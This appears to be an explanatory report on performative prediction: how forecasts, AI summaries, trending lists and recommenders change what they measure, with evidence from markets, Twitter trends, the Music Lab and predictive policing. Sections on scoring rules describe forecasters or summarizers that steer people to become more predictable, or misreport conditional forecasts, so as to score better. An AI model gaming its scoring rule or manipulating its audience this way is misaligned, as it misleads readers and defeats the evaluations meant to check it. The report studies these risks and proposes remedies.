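In the first example, suppose the platform treats its published share as the probability that any given user will discuss the topic. It scores that probability by the average squared error over individual users, counting each user as 1 if they discuss the topic and 0 if they don't.

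| Published share | Actual share | Gap | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The accurate figure is stable, but publishing 100% gets a better score. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error into two parts that explain why. If the forecast is *f* and the actual probability is *q*, the error is

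(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable people are and is largest when *q* is one half. Publishing 100% adds 0.04 to the first part but takes 0.08 off the second, because a crowd in which 80% of people do the same thing is easier to predict than one in which 60% do. An optimizer can therefore do better by making people more alike, even if it describes them less accurately.

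Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error *learning*, which fits people as they are, and *steering*, which moves them to where the error is smaller. In the coin example from the previous section, the optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε), while the stable one is μ/(1 − ε). When ε is positive, the optimal model exaggerates the coin's bias because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased.

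The incentive depends on what the platform scores. If it compares the published share with the total share instead of with individual users, the unpredictable part of the error almost disappears in a large audience. Publishing 0.6 then has an error of nearly zero, and no other published share does better.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. If the loss changes by at most *L* per unit of change in the data, has strong convexity γ, and the sensitivity of the data is ε, then

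*distance between a stable and an optimal model ≤ 2Lε/γ*

The limit applies to the distance between any stable model and any optimal one, but it guarantees they are close only when influence is weak. In the table's example, *L*/γ is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the limit is 1, which is the whole range of possible shares. The actual distance is 0.4. If ε were 0.05, the two could differ by at most 0.1.

When a model strongly influences what it predicts, a stable model can even be the worst one available. In an example from Perdomo's 2025 paper, an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast when the forecast is at most one half, and 0.01 below it otherwise. A forecaster that randomizes between one half and a value just above it is stable and almost perfectly calibrated. But the event remains a coin flip, so the forecaster's squared error is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast could produce here,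 while forecasting 0 or 1 would give an error of 0.01. This would never show up in the forecaster's own data, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

Steering is not always bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many models are built to change the outcomes they predict, as when a hospital predicts an illness so that it can prevent it. But a platform that presents its summary as a description has not told readers that it is trying to influence them.

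### How scoring rules reward inaccurate reports

A *scoring rule* assigns a score to a forecast based on what then happens. The rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster can get the highest expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. One such rule is based on squared error. Another uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Developers use the negative of this logarithm as the loss for training language models.

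These rules are proper only if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues studied a forecaster that knows how people will react to its report. They call a report honest if it matches what the forecaster believes about the outcome once the report is made. For every strictly proper rule, they showed that some reactions make the only honest report score worse than a dishonest one. This can happen even when the reaction is weak enough for the simple loop to settle. If the reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the highest-scoring report is almost never honest, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

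The errors can be large. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear reactions, the best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities it brought about (measured as the square root of the summed squared differences). In a quarter of cases, the distance was about 0.14 or more. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the forum post that preceded the paper, suggested that the same pressure might explain human overconfidence. If confidence makes success more likely, being somewhat more confident than the facts justify can help.

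A summarizer will not necessarily learn to steer what people write. Training on a fixed set of texts gives a model no reward for changing later posts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways steering could still arise by accident. A model might learn to search through possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or competition might favor models whose predictions make the world more predictable. Something similar could happen if a platform tests several summarizers on live topics and keeps the one whose summaries best match later posts, because this test would reward summaries that people copy as well as those that describe the topic well.

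### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to hold people's reaction fixed while choosing the next report, as ordinary retraining does. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson discuss a version for gradient training in which the training signal ignores the prediction's effect on the world. If the process settles, it settles on an honest report, and the forecaster gets no reward for preferring one honest report to another. But the starting point then determines which one it reaches. In the bank example, repeated forecasts that start at 59% end at 10%, and those that start at 61% end at 90%.

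For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues designed scoring rules that make the error as small as desired if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to the forecast. They proved that any rule with this guarantee must penalize the same mistake much more at some probabilities than at others. Under their rules, with a feedback strength of 0.5 and an error limit of 0.01, a mistake near a probability of two thirds lowers the forecaster's score about 360 times as much as the same mistake near one half. They also proved that no rule can give this guarantee for three or more outcomes.

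Another approach is to make the forecast conditional on how people respond. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a Covid-19 forecast. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast is high, and distancing prevents the wave, then neither a high nor a low forecast can be correct. A forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it is correct either way. This works only if the condition captures every way the forecast affects the outcome, which is plausible for one official decision but much less so for a crowd that may joke about a summary, copy it or object to it.

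Conditional forecasts also give forecasters a new way to cheat. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it claims the better action has a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The lie goes undetected because nobody tries the better action. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general.

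They propose two ways around it. One is to pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, which requires defining a good outcome. A platform could easily define it as engagement. The other is to estimate the unpredictable part of the error and subtract it, so that only the gap between forecast and outcome counts. That estimate requires at least two outcomes under each condition that occurs, which a platform with thousands of readers could collect but a forecaster of a single event could not.

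Hudson instead scores forecasters against each other. If each one's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of its rivals, making the outcome easier to predict helps them all equally, so none improves its score by doing so. In toy experiments, training on this objective prevented manipulation and removed manipulation that models had already learned. The main proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, but rival summarizers reading the same nine posts would be far from knowing them. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to a two-outcome model and constructs simple scoring rules that discourage manipulation in that setting.

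Heitzig's proposal addresses the choice among several accurate figures. The AI reports a range chosen by a rule set in advance. One end of the range is the outcome if the AI gives no answer, and the other is the accurate figure that repeated forecasting would reach from there. This holds when the outcome varies continuously with the published figure, a higher figure never lowers the outcome, and the reaction to a range never falls outside the reactions to the individual figures within it. In the first example, the platform would report "between 30% and 60%", which shows readers both the outside interest and the level that the loop would sustain.

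This range leaves out accurate figures that the process would never reach. A second version includes every accurate figure, but for the startup it runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which is too wide to be of much use to the founder. Both versions also require the platform to know how people would react to reports it has never published. It observes reactions only to the report it publishes, so it would have to estimate the rest.

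## What do financial markets show about reports that move what they report?

A share price summarizes what traders think a company is worth, and the same traders look at it when they decide what to buy or sell. Markets therefore have a loop much like the summary loop. Researchers have used detailed market records to estimate the strength of this feedback.

### Reflexivity and performativity

The investor George Soros calls this two-way influence *reflexivity*. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) starts from the propositions that people never perfectly understand a situation they are part of, and that they change the situation by acting on their imperfect views. Thinking therefore has a *cognitive function*, understanding the world, and a *manipulative function*, changing it to one's advantage. When both operate at once, the facts no longer provide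 an independent test of a person's views. For example, saying "I love you" can change how the listener feels, and the listener's response can change how the speaker feels, whereas "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes.

Soros argues that market prices can change the company earnings they are supposed to reflect, for example when a company sells new shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year on 10 million shares, or $1 per share, and can earn 5% a year on any new money. If it sells a million new shares at $30, its earnings rise to about $1.05 per share. If it sells them at $15, they fall to about $0.98. A high price can therefore raise the earnings that help justify it, at least for a while. Soros calls feedback negative when it brings people's views and reality closer together, and positive when it drives them apart. Positive feedback cannot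 last forever, because the gap eventually becomes too large to ignore.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished several senses in which a financial model can be *performative*. In the weakest sense, traders use the model. In a stronger sense, using it changes what happens in the market. In the strongest sense, using it makes the market behave more like the model. MacKenzie also recognized that using a model can make it less accurate. His main example was the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are rights to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Option prices moved closer to the formula after traders adopted it in the 1970s, then moved away from it after the 1987 crash. An AI summary is performative in the strongest sense if it makes posts more like the summary, as happened with comments in the simulated social media experiments.

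### Is the idea too vague?

Soros accepts "only up to a point" that reflexivity is obvious, and replies that it contradicts basic assumptions of economics. An economist could answer that equilibrium theory already covers reflexivity. Under *rational expectations*, people's forecasts are right on average even though they affect the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani also showed in 1954 that a forecaster could allow for the effect of making a prediction public.

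Soros replies that equilibrium is an extreme case of negative feedback that markets rarely reach. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal macroeconomics and finance theory*, partly agree. They argue that standard models assume away the uncertainty Soros has in mind, in which people don't know the probabilities. Soros's reply has some merit, because a stable point can exist without people ever reaching it.

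The charge of vagueness is harder to answer, because if feedback can be positive or negative and can switch between the two, almost any price history fits the theory. Performativity has the same problem. The philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to stretching the word far beyond J. L. Austin's original meaning, an utterance that does something by being spoken, such as a promise. MacKenzie has since helped review how scholars use the term, in Unal, Polillo and colleagues (2025), *The modes of performativity*. In a post about that review, *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), Economic Sociology & Political Economy acknowledges that the term risked becoming "a vague slogan". To use the idea, platform designers need a numerical measure of how strong the feedback is.

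### The branching ratio

The *Hawkes process* provides such a number. It is a model of events that make further events more likely, and seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. In a market, an event might be a change in price:

*rate of events now = μ + the sum of φ(time since the event) over all past events*

Here μ is the rate at which outside events arrive, such as price changes caused by news. φ is the extra rate that a past event contributes, which usually fades with time. The area under φ is the *branching ratio*, *n*, the average number of events that each event triggers directly.

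One outside event triggers *n* events on average, these trigger *n*² more, and so on. If *n* is below 1, the total, including the original event, is

1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ + … = 1/(1 − *n*)

The long-run rate of events is therefore μ/(1 − *n*), which has the same form as the stable point *a*/(1 − *g*) in the linear model. With a branching ratio of 0.5, each outside event leads to an average of two events, counting itself, and with 0.9 it leads to ten.

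But *n* includes every way one event can trigger another, so *g* can't be worked out from *n* alone. Suppose each post leads to 0.6 further posts through replies and copying, and to 0.2 more because it appears in a summary. Then *n* is 0.8, and there are five posts in total for each one that arose independently. Without the summary there would be 2.5. The summary therefore accounts for half the posts, which makes *g* 0.5 if people finish replying within one round.

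### Two teams, one market, different answers

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, made what they believed was the first estimate of the branching ratio *n* for a market. They used about 24 million price changes between 1998 and 2010 in the E-mini S&P 500 futures contract, which is heavily traded and tracks a US stock index. They fitted the model separately to windows of 10 to 30 minutes and assumed that each event's influence fades exponentially. The branching ratio was about 0.3 until mid-2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By this estimate, an outside event led to about 1.4 price changes at the start of the period and about four at the end. They linked the rise to the spread of automated trading.

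They also compared two sharp falls in 2010. On April 27, prices fell after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, and *n* stayed in its usual range. On May 6, during a "flash crash" that automated traders amplified, *n* rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. It was already unusually high about 15 minutes before the peak. A measure that separates outside news from feedback should behave this way, but two hand-picked days cannot show how often it would give a false alarm.

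Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found that *n* had been close to 1 throughout 1998–2011. They fitted two months of data at a time and let an event's influence fade by a power law, which has a much longer tail than an exponential. They argued that a 30-minute window misses most of the slow feedback, and that *n* seemed to rise because faster trading brought more of the feedback within the window. To test this, they simulated markets in which *n* was always 1 but reactions sped up over the years. When they applied Filimonov and Sornette's method to these simulations, they got a branching ratio below 1 that rose steadily.

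Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied the same year in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model*. They showed that long windows have the opposite problem, because the rate of outside events can change within them. When they simulated events with no feedback but occasional changes in the outside rate, the fitted *n* was close to 1. They stood by their estimate of 0.7 to 0.8.

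A simpler way of estimating *n* shows how this can happen. It uses only the average and variance of the number of events per period:

*n* ≈ 1 − √(average/variance)

If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance equals the average and *n* is 0. Feedback raises the variance by making events cluster, but changes in outside interest also raise it. Suppose people post independently about a topic, at an average of 50 posts per hour on half of the days and 150 on the others. The average over all hours is 100 and the variance is 2,600, so the formula gives an *n* of 0.8 even though no post has triggered another. A platform could easily mistake outside interest for feedback on topics such as sports, where interest rises on game days.

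The disagreement remains unresolved. Herrera-Marín (2026) proves in *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* that very slow feedback looks almost the same as outside events in a finite record, even when outside events occur at a steady rate. Halving an estimate's error normally takes four times as much data. If influence fades as slowly as Hardiman and colleagues found over long periods, Herrera-Marín's formula implies that halving the worst-case error takes about 19 times as much.

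A branching ratio just below 1 could also be an average that includes short runaway periods, when the ratio is above 1. Sornette (2026), in *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes*, simulated a process whose branching ratio was usually 0.65 but rose to 1.35 for a while. A standard fit, which assumes a constant *n*, typically gave 0.96. Sornette also cites estimates that some cascades of retweets have a branching ratio above 1 in their first minutes to hours. Those hours may matter most for a trending topic, but a fit to several weeks of posts would not show them.

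Counting one event as two can also inflate estimates of feedback. In *Event definition and the branching ratio*, Lee (2026) examined quotes for eight heavily traded US stocks, in a feed that combines quotes from many exchanges. When a price moves, the exchanges' updates arrive a fraction of a millisecond apart, so the feed often records one move as two. The Hawkes model then treats the second record as a reaction to the first. It estimated about three times as much feedback within one second from uncorrected data as from corrected data. A social platform that counts a post and its automatic copy on another account as two events would have the same problem.

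Given these results, a platform probably couldn't measure how strong its summaries' feedback is just by fitting a curve to its activity logs. Markets have some of the best data available on human activity, yet researchers still disagree about whether an outside event leads to four price changes or far more.

### How one visit to an old article moved United's share price

On September 8, 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost about three quarters of their value in minutes after investors mistook an old article about its 2002 bankruptcy for new reporting. The reconstruction below draws on records from Google and from Tribune, the newspaper company that published the original article, and on *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, by Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009). All times are Eastern.

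| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 1:00 a.m. | The 2002 article gets one visit on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper |
| 1:17 a.m. | Google's crawler, a program that collects web pages, finds no link to the article in the business section |
| 1:36 a.m. | The crawler finds a link in a list of the most viewed stories, and Google News indexes the article as new |
| 1:39 a.m. | The first reader arrives from Google News |
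| Monday, 10:53 a.m. | An investment newsletter sends a summary to Bloomberg's terminals, with the shares at about $11.85 |
| 10:57 a.m. | The price starts to fall sharply |
| 11:00 a.m. | It reaches $3 |
| 11:07 a.m. | The Nasdaq exchange halts trading, with the price back at about $8 |
| 11:16 a.m. | Bloomberg publishes United's denial |
| 12:30 p.m. | Trading resumes at about $11.25 |
| 4:00 p.m. | The shares close at $10.92, down 11.2% from the previous close |

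Tribune believed that the single visit had put the article on the list, because so few people were reading business news in the middle of the night. According to its statement in domain-b's *Tribune blames Google for confusion over old UA report* (2008), Google's crawler had visited the same article a few days earlier and apparently treated it as old. The link from the list was new. Cohen (2008) explained in Google's *Update on United Airlines story* that the article itself had no date, but the page around it showed the current date. The crawler took the new link and that date as signs of a new story.

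One of the newsletter's reporters then searched the web for "bankruptcy 2008", found the article and mistook it for current news, according to the Los Angeles Times story *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*. The old article gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at around $12, which was a strong clue that it was out of date. But the one-line summary on Bloomberg left out the price, and a trader who wanted to sell before everyone else had little reason to open the original.

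Each step relied on the one before it as evidence that the story was new or important, although the first evidence may have been a single click. The size of the audience also mattered. Columbia Journalism Review noted that the misdated article had been on the web for about 33 hours without apparent harm before it reached the terminals.

Most of this was a one-way chain of events, but it included one small loop, because readers who came from Google News added to the views that could keep the article on the list. The falling price may also have led other traders to sell, but the timeline does not distinguish them from traders who had read the summary.

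### The effect outlasted the correction

Carvalho and colleagues estimated what United's shares would have been worth without the false report. They based the estimate on how the shares usually moved with the stock market, an index of airline shares and the price of oil. After three trading sessions, the actual price was still lower than normal fluctuations would explain. Excluding the day of the report, it averaged 19% below the estimate for the rest of that week. It returned to the estimated level only about a week after the report.

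This is surprising because Bloomberg had published the correction an hour before trading resumed. Carvalho and colleagues tested whether traders had found the shares harder to buy and sell, become more wary of news about United, or worried about its links to banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed. None of these explanations fitted the data well. One company in such an unusual week is weak evidence for how long false reports usually affect prices, but four other large US airlines showed a similar, smaller effect.

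Old news can move prices even when it is true. Carvalho and colleagues describe a 2001 study of EntreMed, a biotechnology company whose shares soared after a front-page *New York Times* article about a scientific result. The journal *Nature* had published the result more than five months earlier, and the *Times* had already covered it less prominently. They also summarize a broader study by the economist Paul Tetlock, an early version of his 2011 paper on stale news. Tetlock classed news as stale if, for example, another story about the company had appeared in the previous week. Prices tended to reverse more after stale news than after fresh news, which suggests that some investors had reacted to the same information twice. A summary loop could cause similar double counting by presenting reactions to an old story as a new development.

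A false report can also come true soon afterward. On April 7, 2025, posts on X claimed that White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on new tariffs. CNBC repeated the claim, and US stocks jumped, then fell back when the White House denied it. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause for most countries. The jump had given the administration an unplanned test of how investors would respond to a pause, but we can't tell from the price movements whether this affected the decision.

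### What a trending list lacks

The United case also shows markets correcting themselves. The price recovered from $3 to about $8, more than half of its fall since the newsletter's summary, before Nasdaq halted trading and Bloomberg published the denial. Anyone who realized that the article was old could make money by buying, which pushed the price back up. Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, so people who had bought at $3 kept their profit at the expense of those who had sold to them.

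A trending list offers no such reward. Someone who knew that Klay Thompson had not vandalized any houses could not bet against the story, and posting a correction could have helped keep it on the list.

A high branching ratio in markets is therefore less alarming than the same ratio would be for a trending list. The ratio counts price changes in either direction, so a fall to $3 and the recovery both add to the activity. Feedback can make prices change often while they still stay near a sensible level. A trending list ranks topics by activity, so any activity that feedback adds counts directly toward a topic's rank.

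The correction in markets has limits, though. It took about a week to finish in United's case, and traders can sometimes make more money by joining a bubble than by betting against it. It also works best when something outside the market will eventually settle the question, such as whether a company has gone bankrupt. Each new guest's stay provides a similar check on hotel reviews, but nothing comparable settles how much attention a topic deserves.

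Markets also use trading halts, which don't depend on anyone making a profit. The halt in United's shares lasted 83 minutes, which gave the denial and the correction time to reach traders before trading resumed. A platform could pause a summary in the same way, but it would first have to notice the problem. That would be harder than noticing a share price fall by three quarters in minutes, because a false story climbing a trending list looks much like a true one.

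## How much do trending lists and recommendations create the popularity they display?

A topic usually gets onto a trending list because people are already talking about it, so if posts then increase, the cause could be the list or whatever started the conversation. To separate the two, researchers need topics that reached the list without much public interest. People who manipulate trending lists have put hundreds of such topics on them.

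### Fake trends as a natural experiment

*Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues, 2023) examines hashtags that manipulators pushed onto Twitter's trending page in 2019, years before Grok wrote summaries there. In Turkey, attackers used compromised accounts to post the same hashtag at once, in tweets made of random Turkish words. They deleted the tweets within seconds, but the burst was enough to get the hashtag listed, so the page displayed a topic that hardly any remaining tweets mentioned. The study covers 418 of these hashtags, mostly illicit advertisements and political appeals.

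In India, the study covers 75 hashtags that the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) promoted during the general election. Organizers shared documents of ready-made tweets in WhatsApp groups, and volunteers pasted the tweets into Twitter at an agreed time. The researchers had the messages and documents, so they could identify these tweets and remove them from the count.

These campaigns did not respond to events such as a football match or an earthquake, so outside events are unlikely to explain any later increase in tweets. That leaves two main ways for users to discover a hashtag, through an account they follow or on the trending page. The researchers collected the follower networks and assumed that anyone who used a hashtag after an account they followed had learned of it there. They attributed the remaining tweets to the trending page. They then compared the number of tweets in each five-minute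 period before and after the hashtag reached the trending page, allowing for differences between hashtags and for growth already under way.

Listing a hashtag as trending increased new tweets by about 130% in Turkey and between 60% and 70% in India within five minutes. The estimate for Turkey is imprecise, with standard errors that imply a range of roughly 70% to 200%. For India, the researchers did not know exactly when each hashtag reached the page. When they left out the uncertain hour, the estimate barely changed but became too imprecise to rule out no effect.

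In absolute terms, the effect was about one extra tweet per minute, and it faded quickly. Reaching the top ten in Turkey added another 4%, which could easily be due to chance. Schlessinger and colleagues concluded that the trending page might not be very powerful for setting the agenda.

The study's method could overstate or understate the page's effect. Some people counted as finding a hashtag on the page may have seen it in Twitter's algorithmic feed instead, which would exaggerate the effect. But the study counted anyone who followed a participating account as having learned of the hashtag there, even if they never saw the tweet. One official BJP account had 17.4 million followers by 2022, so a single tweet from an account like that could exclude millions of people from the measured effect. The study also leaves out people who liked or retweeted a post without writing their own.

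The page seems to have mattered more for where a hashtag spread. In India, people who found a hashtag on the page tweeted less and had fewer followers than other participants, but they exposed about 40% of their followers to it, compared with 20% for people who found it through accounts they followed. A list can therefore carry a topic into groups it would not otherwise reach, even if it adds few posts overall.

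### Why 130% is not the feedback strength

The 130% increase measures the extra tweets relative to the few that people were posting just before the hashtag was listed, while feedback strength, *g*, measures them relative to all the activity that the list reported. The increase therefore doesn't mean that *g* was 1.3. If it had been, the hashtags would have shown runaway growth, and they didn't.

Suppose attackers post 500 tweets to get a hashtag listed. Other people post four tweets in the five minutes before it appears on the list and nine in the five minutes after. Their tweets increase by 125%, but listing the hashtag has produced only five new tweets for the 500 reported. If a round lasts five minutes, *g* is 5/500, or 0.01. For a topic that already had 500 genuine tweets every five minutes, the same five tweets would be an increase of 1%.

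The study also compares being on the list with being off it, which measures something like the fixed boost from listing in the earlier threshold example. This comparison does not show how the boost changes with the amount of activity reported. A boost of one tweet per minute is unlikely to keep a hashtag on a list that took a coordinated attack to reach, so these hashtags were probably at little risk of lock-in.

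A full estimate of feedback would also have to include the page's indirect effects, such as later tweets by people who learned of the hashtag from someone who had found it there. Schlessinger and colleagues attributed those tweets to the follower network, which makes sense because they wanted to measure the page's immediate effect.

### Hit songs in parallel worlds

Most people have little reason to tweet an advertisement for a gambling site. A list may have more influence over things people might enjoy, such as songs. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested this on the Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants. They could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

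One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. Everyone else also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these people among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero. If a song's success depended only on its quality, all eight worlds should have produced much the same hits.

Salganik and colleagues compared eight separate "worlds", in which listeners saw how often others in their world had downloaded each song, with a group that saw no counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group without counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost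 any other result was possible. A song's success depended partly on the tastes of whoever happened to arrive early, which is an example of lock-in.

The researchers ran the experiment twice with different layouts. In the first, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement, so the download counts were the only sign of a song's popularity. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, and success became more unequal and less predictable. The second layout is closer to a trending list, which also ranks topics by popularity.

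Later experiments tried to separate the effect of visible popularity counts from the effect of ranking. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) describes one in which ranking contributed more to unpredictability than the counts did. It also describes a version of the Music Lab, run in a supervised computer room, that found no evidence of social influence. The size of the effect therefore depends a lot on the setting.

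*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the original data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. This limits how far a bad song can rise, since extra listeners who dislike it do not add to its download count. The limit may be weaker when people react to an AI summary without opening the posts, because they skip the equivalent of listening.

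The unpredictability also depends on how a platform uses popularity. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) analyzes a mathematical model of the same kind of market. In that model, if the platform ranks songs by quality but still displays their popularity, the market reliably converges to the same blockbusters. But a platform would first have to know each song's quality. In the Music Lab, that information came from the group that saw no counts, a form of holdout.

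### How far does quality reassert itself?

Salganik and Watts then tested whether false popularity could become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, they inverted the popularity of songs in a market with 12,207 participants, so the least popular songs appeared the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so the inversion did not last for the market as a whole. People also downloaded fewer songs, and the relationship between a song's appeal and its popularity weakened.

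*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* offers a possible explanation for the recovery. Even if many people choose whatever is most popular, the better option becomes slightly more popular if enough others choose what they think is best. That gives later people more reason to choose it, so the social influence that held it back begins to help it. This works best when the difference in quality is obvious, which may be why the top songs recovered and most others did not.

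False popularity and false unpopularity can also have different effects. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarizes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments on a website to start with an extra upvote, a downvote or neither. The extra upvote made later upvotes more likely. The downvote attracted more downvotes, but also enough upvotes to roughly cancel out its effect. If people treat trending topics the same way, they will be better at correcting a platform's mistake when it ranks a topic too low than when it ranks one too high. But they can only do this for topics they can find, and a topic missing from a list is harder to find than a comment.

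### A system learns only from what it shows

Participants in the Music Lab could reach any of the 48 songs, but recommendation systems show each user a small part of a large catalog and get little information about the rest. An item that starts badly may therefore never get a chance to recover.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modeled this problem using the example of software that decides where to send police based on recorded crime. Their model is an urn of colored balls, each representing a recorded crime. Suppose one officer covers two areas, red and black. Every day, the software draws a ball and sends the officer to the area of that color. If the officer finds a crime, the software returns the ball along with another of the same color. Otherwise, it returns only the original ball. The area the officer didn't visit adds nothing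 to the record that day, however much crime it has.

When both areas have the same crime rate, luck determines how the visits are divided. If each color starts with one ball, there is a 50% chance that the first three recorded crimes all come from the same area, which will then receive 80% of the visits. After ten recorded crimes, every possible split from 0–10 to 10–0 is equally likely. The proportions gradually settle, but the software never detects that the crime rates are equal. A longer initial record reduces the effect of chance. If each color starts with 50 balls, the final share of visits to either area will usually be between 40% and 60%.

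Ensign and colleagues proved that when the crime rates differ, the area with the higher rate eventually receives all the visits. In their example of 10% and 11%, dividing visits in proportion to the rates would send about 52% of them to the second area. The table follows this example, starting with 100 recorded crimes in each area and ignoring random variation.

| Total recorded crimes | Share of visits to the area with the 11% rate |
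|---|---|
| 200 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 55% |
| 20,000 | 61% |
| 200,000 | 66% |
| 2 million | 70% |

The process is extremely slow when the rates are this close. With one visit a day, the officer would need about 47 years to reach 2,000 recorded crimes, and a 90% share would take trillions of recorded crimes. For most of that time, luck would matter much more than the difference in crime. A recommendation system works much faster. If it showed two items a million times a day and people clicked at these rates, it would reach the last row in less than three weeks. The more popular item would then get 70% of the exposure because its click rate was one percentage point higher.

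Forgetting old data can make the problem worse. If old balls disappear over time, then once the last black one is gone, the software will never send the officer to the black area again. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, California, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. When they paired the area with the most recorded crime with the next highest, the top area should have received 57% of the visits, but the simulations converged to sending police only there. Trending lists also emphasize recent activity, which helps old errors disappear but leaves a topic that drops off the list with less recorded activity to help it return.

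### Outside reports weaken the loop

Police also learn about crime from residents, who can report it even when no officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the urn, assuming that they reflected the true crime rates. If reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, their formula gives the 11% area 53.6% of the visits in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. Without the reports, that area would get all the visits. In the Oakland example, the busiest area would get about 60% with the reports, compared with a correct share of 57%. The loop still distorts the division of visits, but a steady supply of outside information keeps one area from getting them all.

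Trending lists get information similar to residents' crime reports, because people can post about a topic that isn't listed. Recommendation systems that record clicks only on items they have shown don't get this information. But posts are independent reports only if the list didn't influence their writers, and a platform usually can't tell whether it did. Ensign and colleagues suspected that their own assumption about residents' reports made their results look better than they would be in practice.

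They also found a way to correct the urn. After officers find a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colors. If 90% of visits go to one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes officers find there but only 10% of those they find in the other. This cancels the effect of more frequent visits, and the records converge to the right proportions. The team tried the same correction on a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program whose model resembles the Hawkes process. Its predictions then fluctuated around the correct values, though they remained noisy.

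### What the early recommender simulations assumed

The urn treats all visitors alike, but most recommendation systems are designed to learn individual tastes. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and ten new items in each round. They compared several types of recommender, including one that ranked items by overall popularity and one that used patterns in different users' choices.

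Chaney and colleagues measured how alike two users were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two people who each chose ten items, five of them in common, would score 5/15, or 0.33. Some similarity is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so the researchers compared the results with those of an ideal recommender that knew how much each user would enjoy every item.

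Recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, made users slightly too similar for a while, but users then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders were retrained after every round, users became more similar than the ideal, and their similarity kept increasing without making them any more satisfied. The users who lost the most satisfaction tended to be those whose behavior had become most like their neighbors'. Users' tastes never changed in this simulation, so the increase in similarity came entirely from what the systems showed them.

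The result depends partly on a strong assumption about position. A simulated user would choose the tenth item over the first only if they expected to like it more than six times as much. The researchers based this on how click rates fall with rank, and report that other assumptions about position gave similar results. But click rates also fall with rank because better items tend to be at the top, so click rates may overstate how much position itself matters.

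Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, allowed tastes to change as well. They call a loop *degenerate* if a user's interest in some item can move arbitrarily far from where it began. In the simplest version,

*next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b*

This is the linear model with 1 + *k* in place of *g*, so interest grows without limit if *k* is positive.

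In the main simulation, a recommender system showed a user five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. For many items, clicking made the user more interested and not clicking made them less interested. Every system except one that picked at random quickly narrowed its recommendations to about five items. A system that knew the user's interests exactly narrowed them faster than systems that had to learn from clicks. Better predictions can therefore make a loop worse, because the system more reliably selects items whose appeal is already growing.

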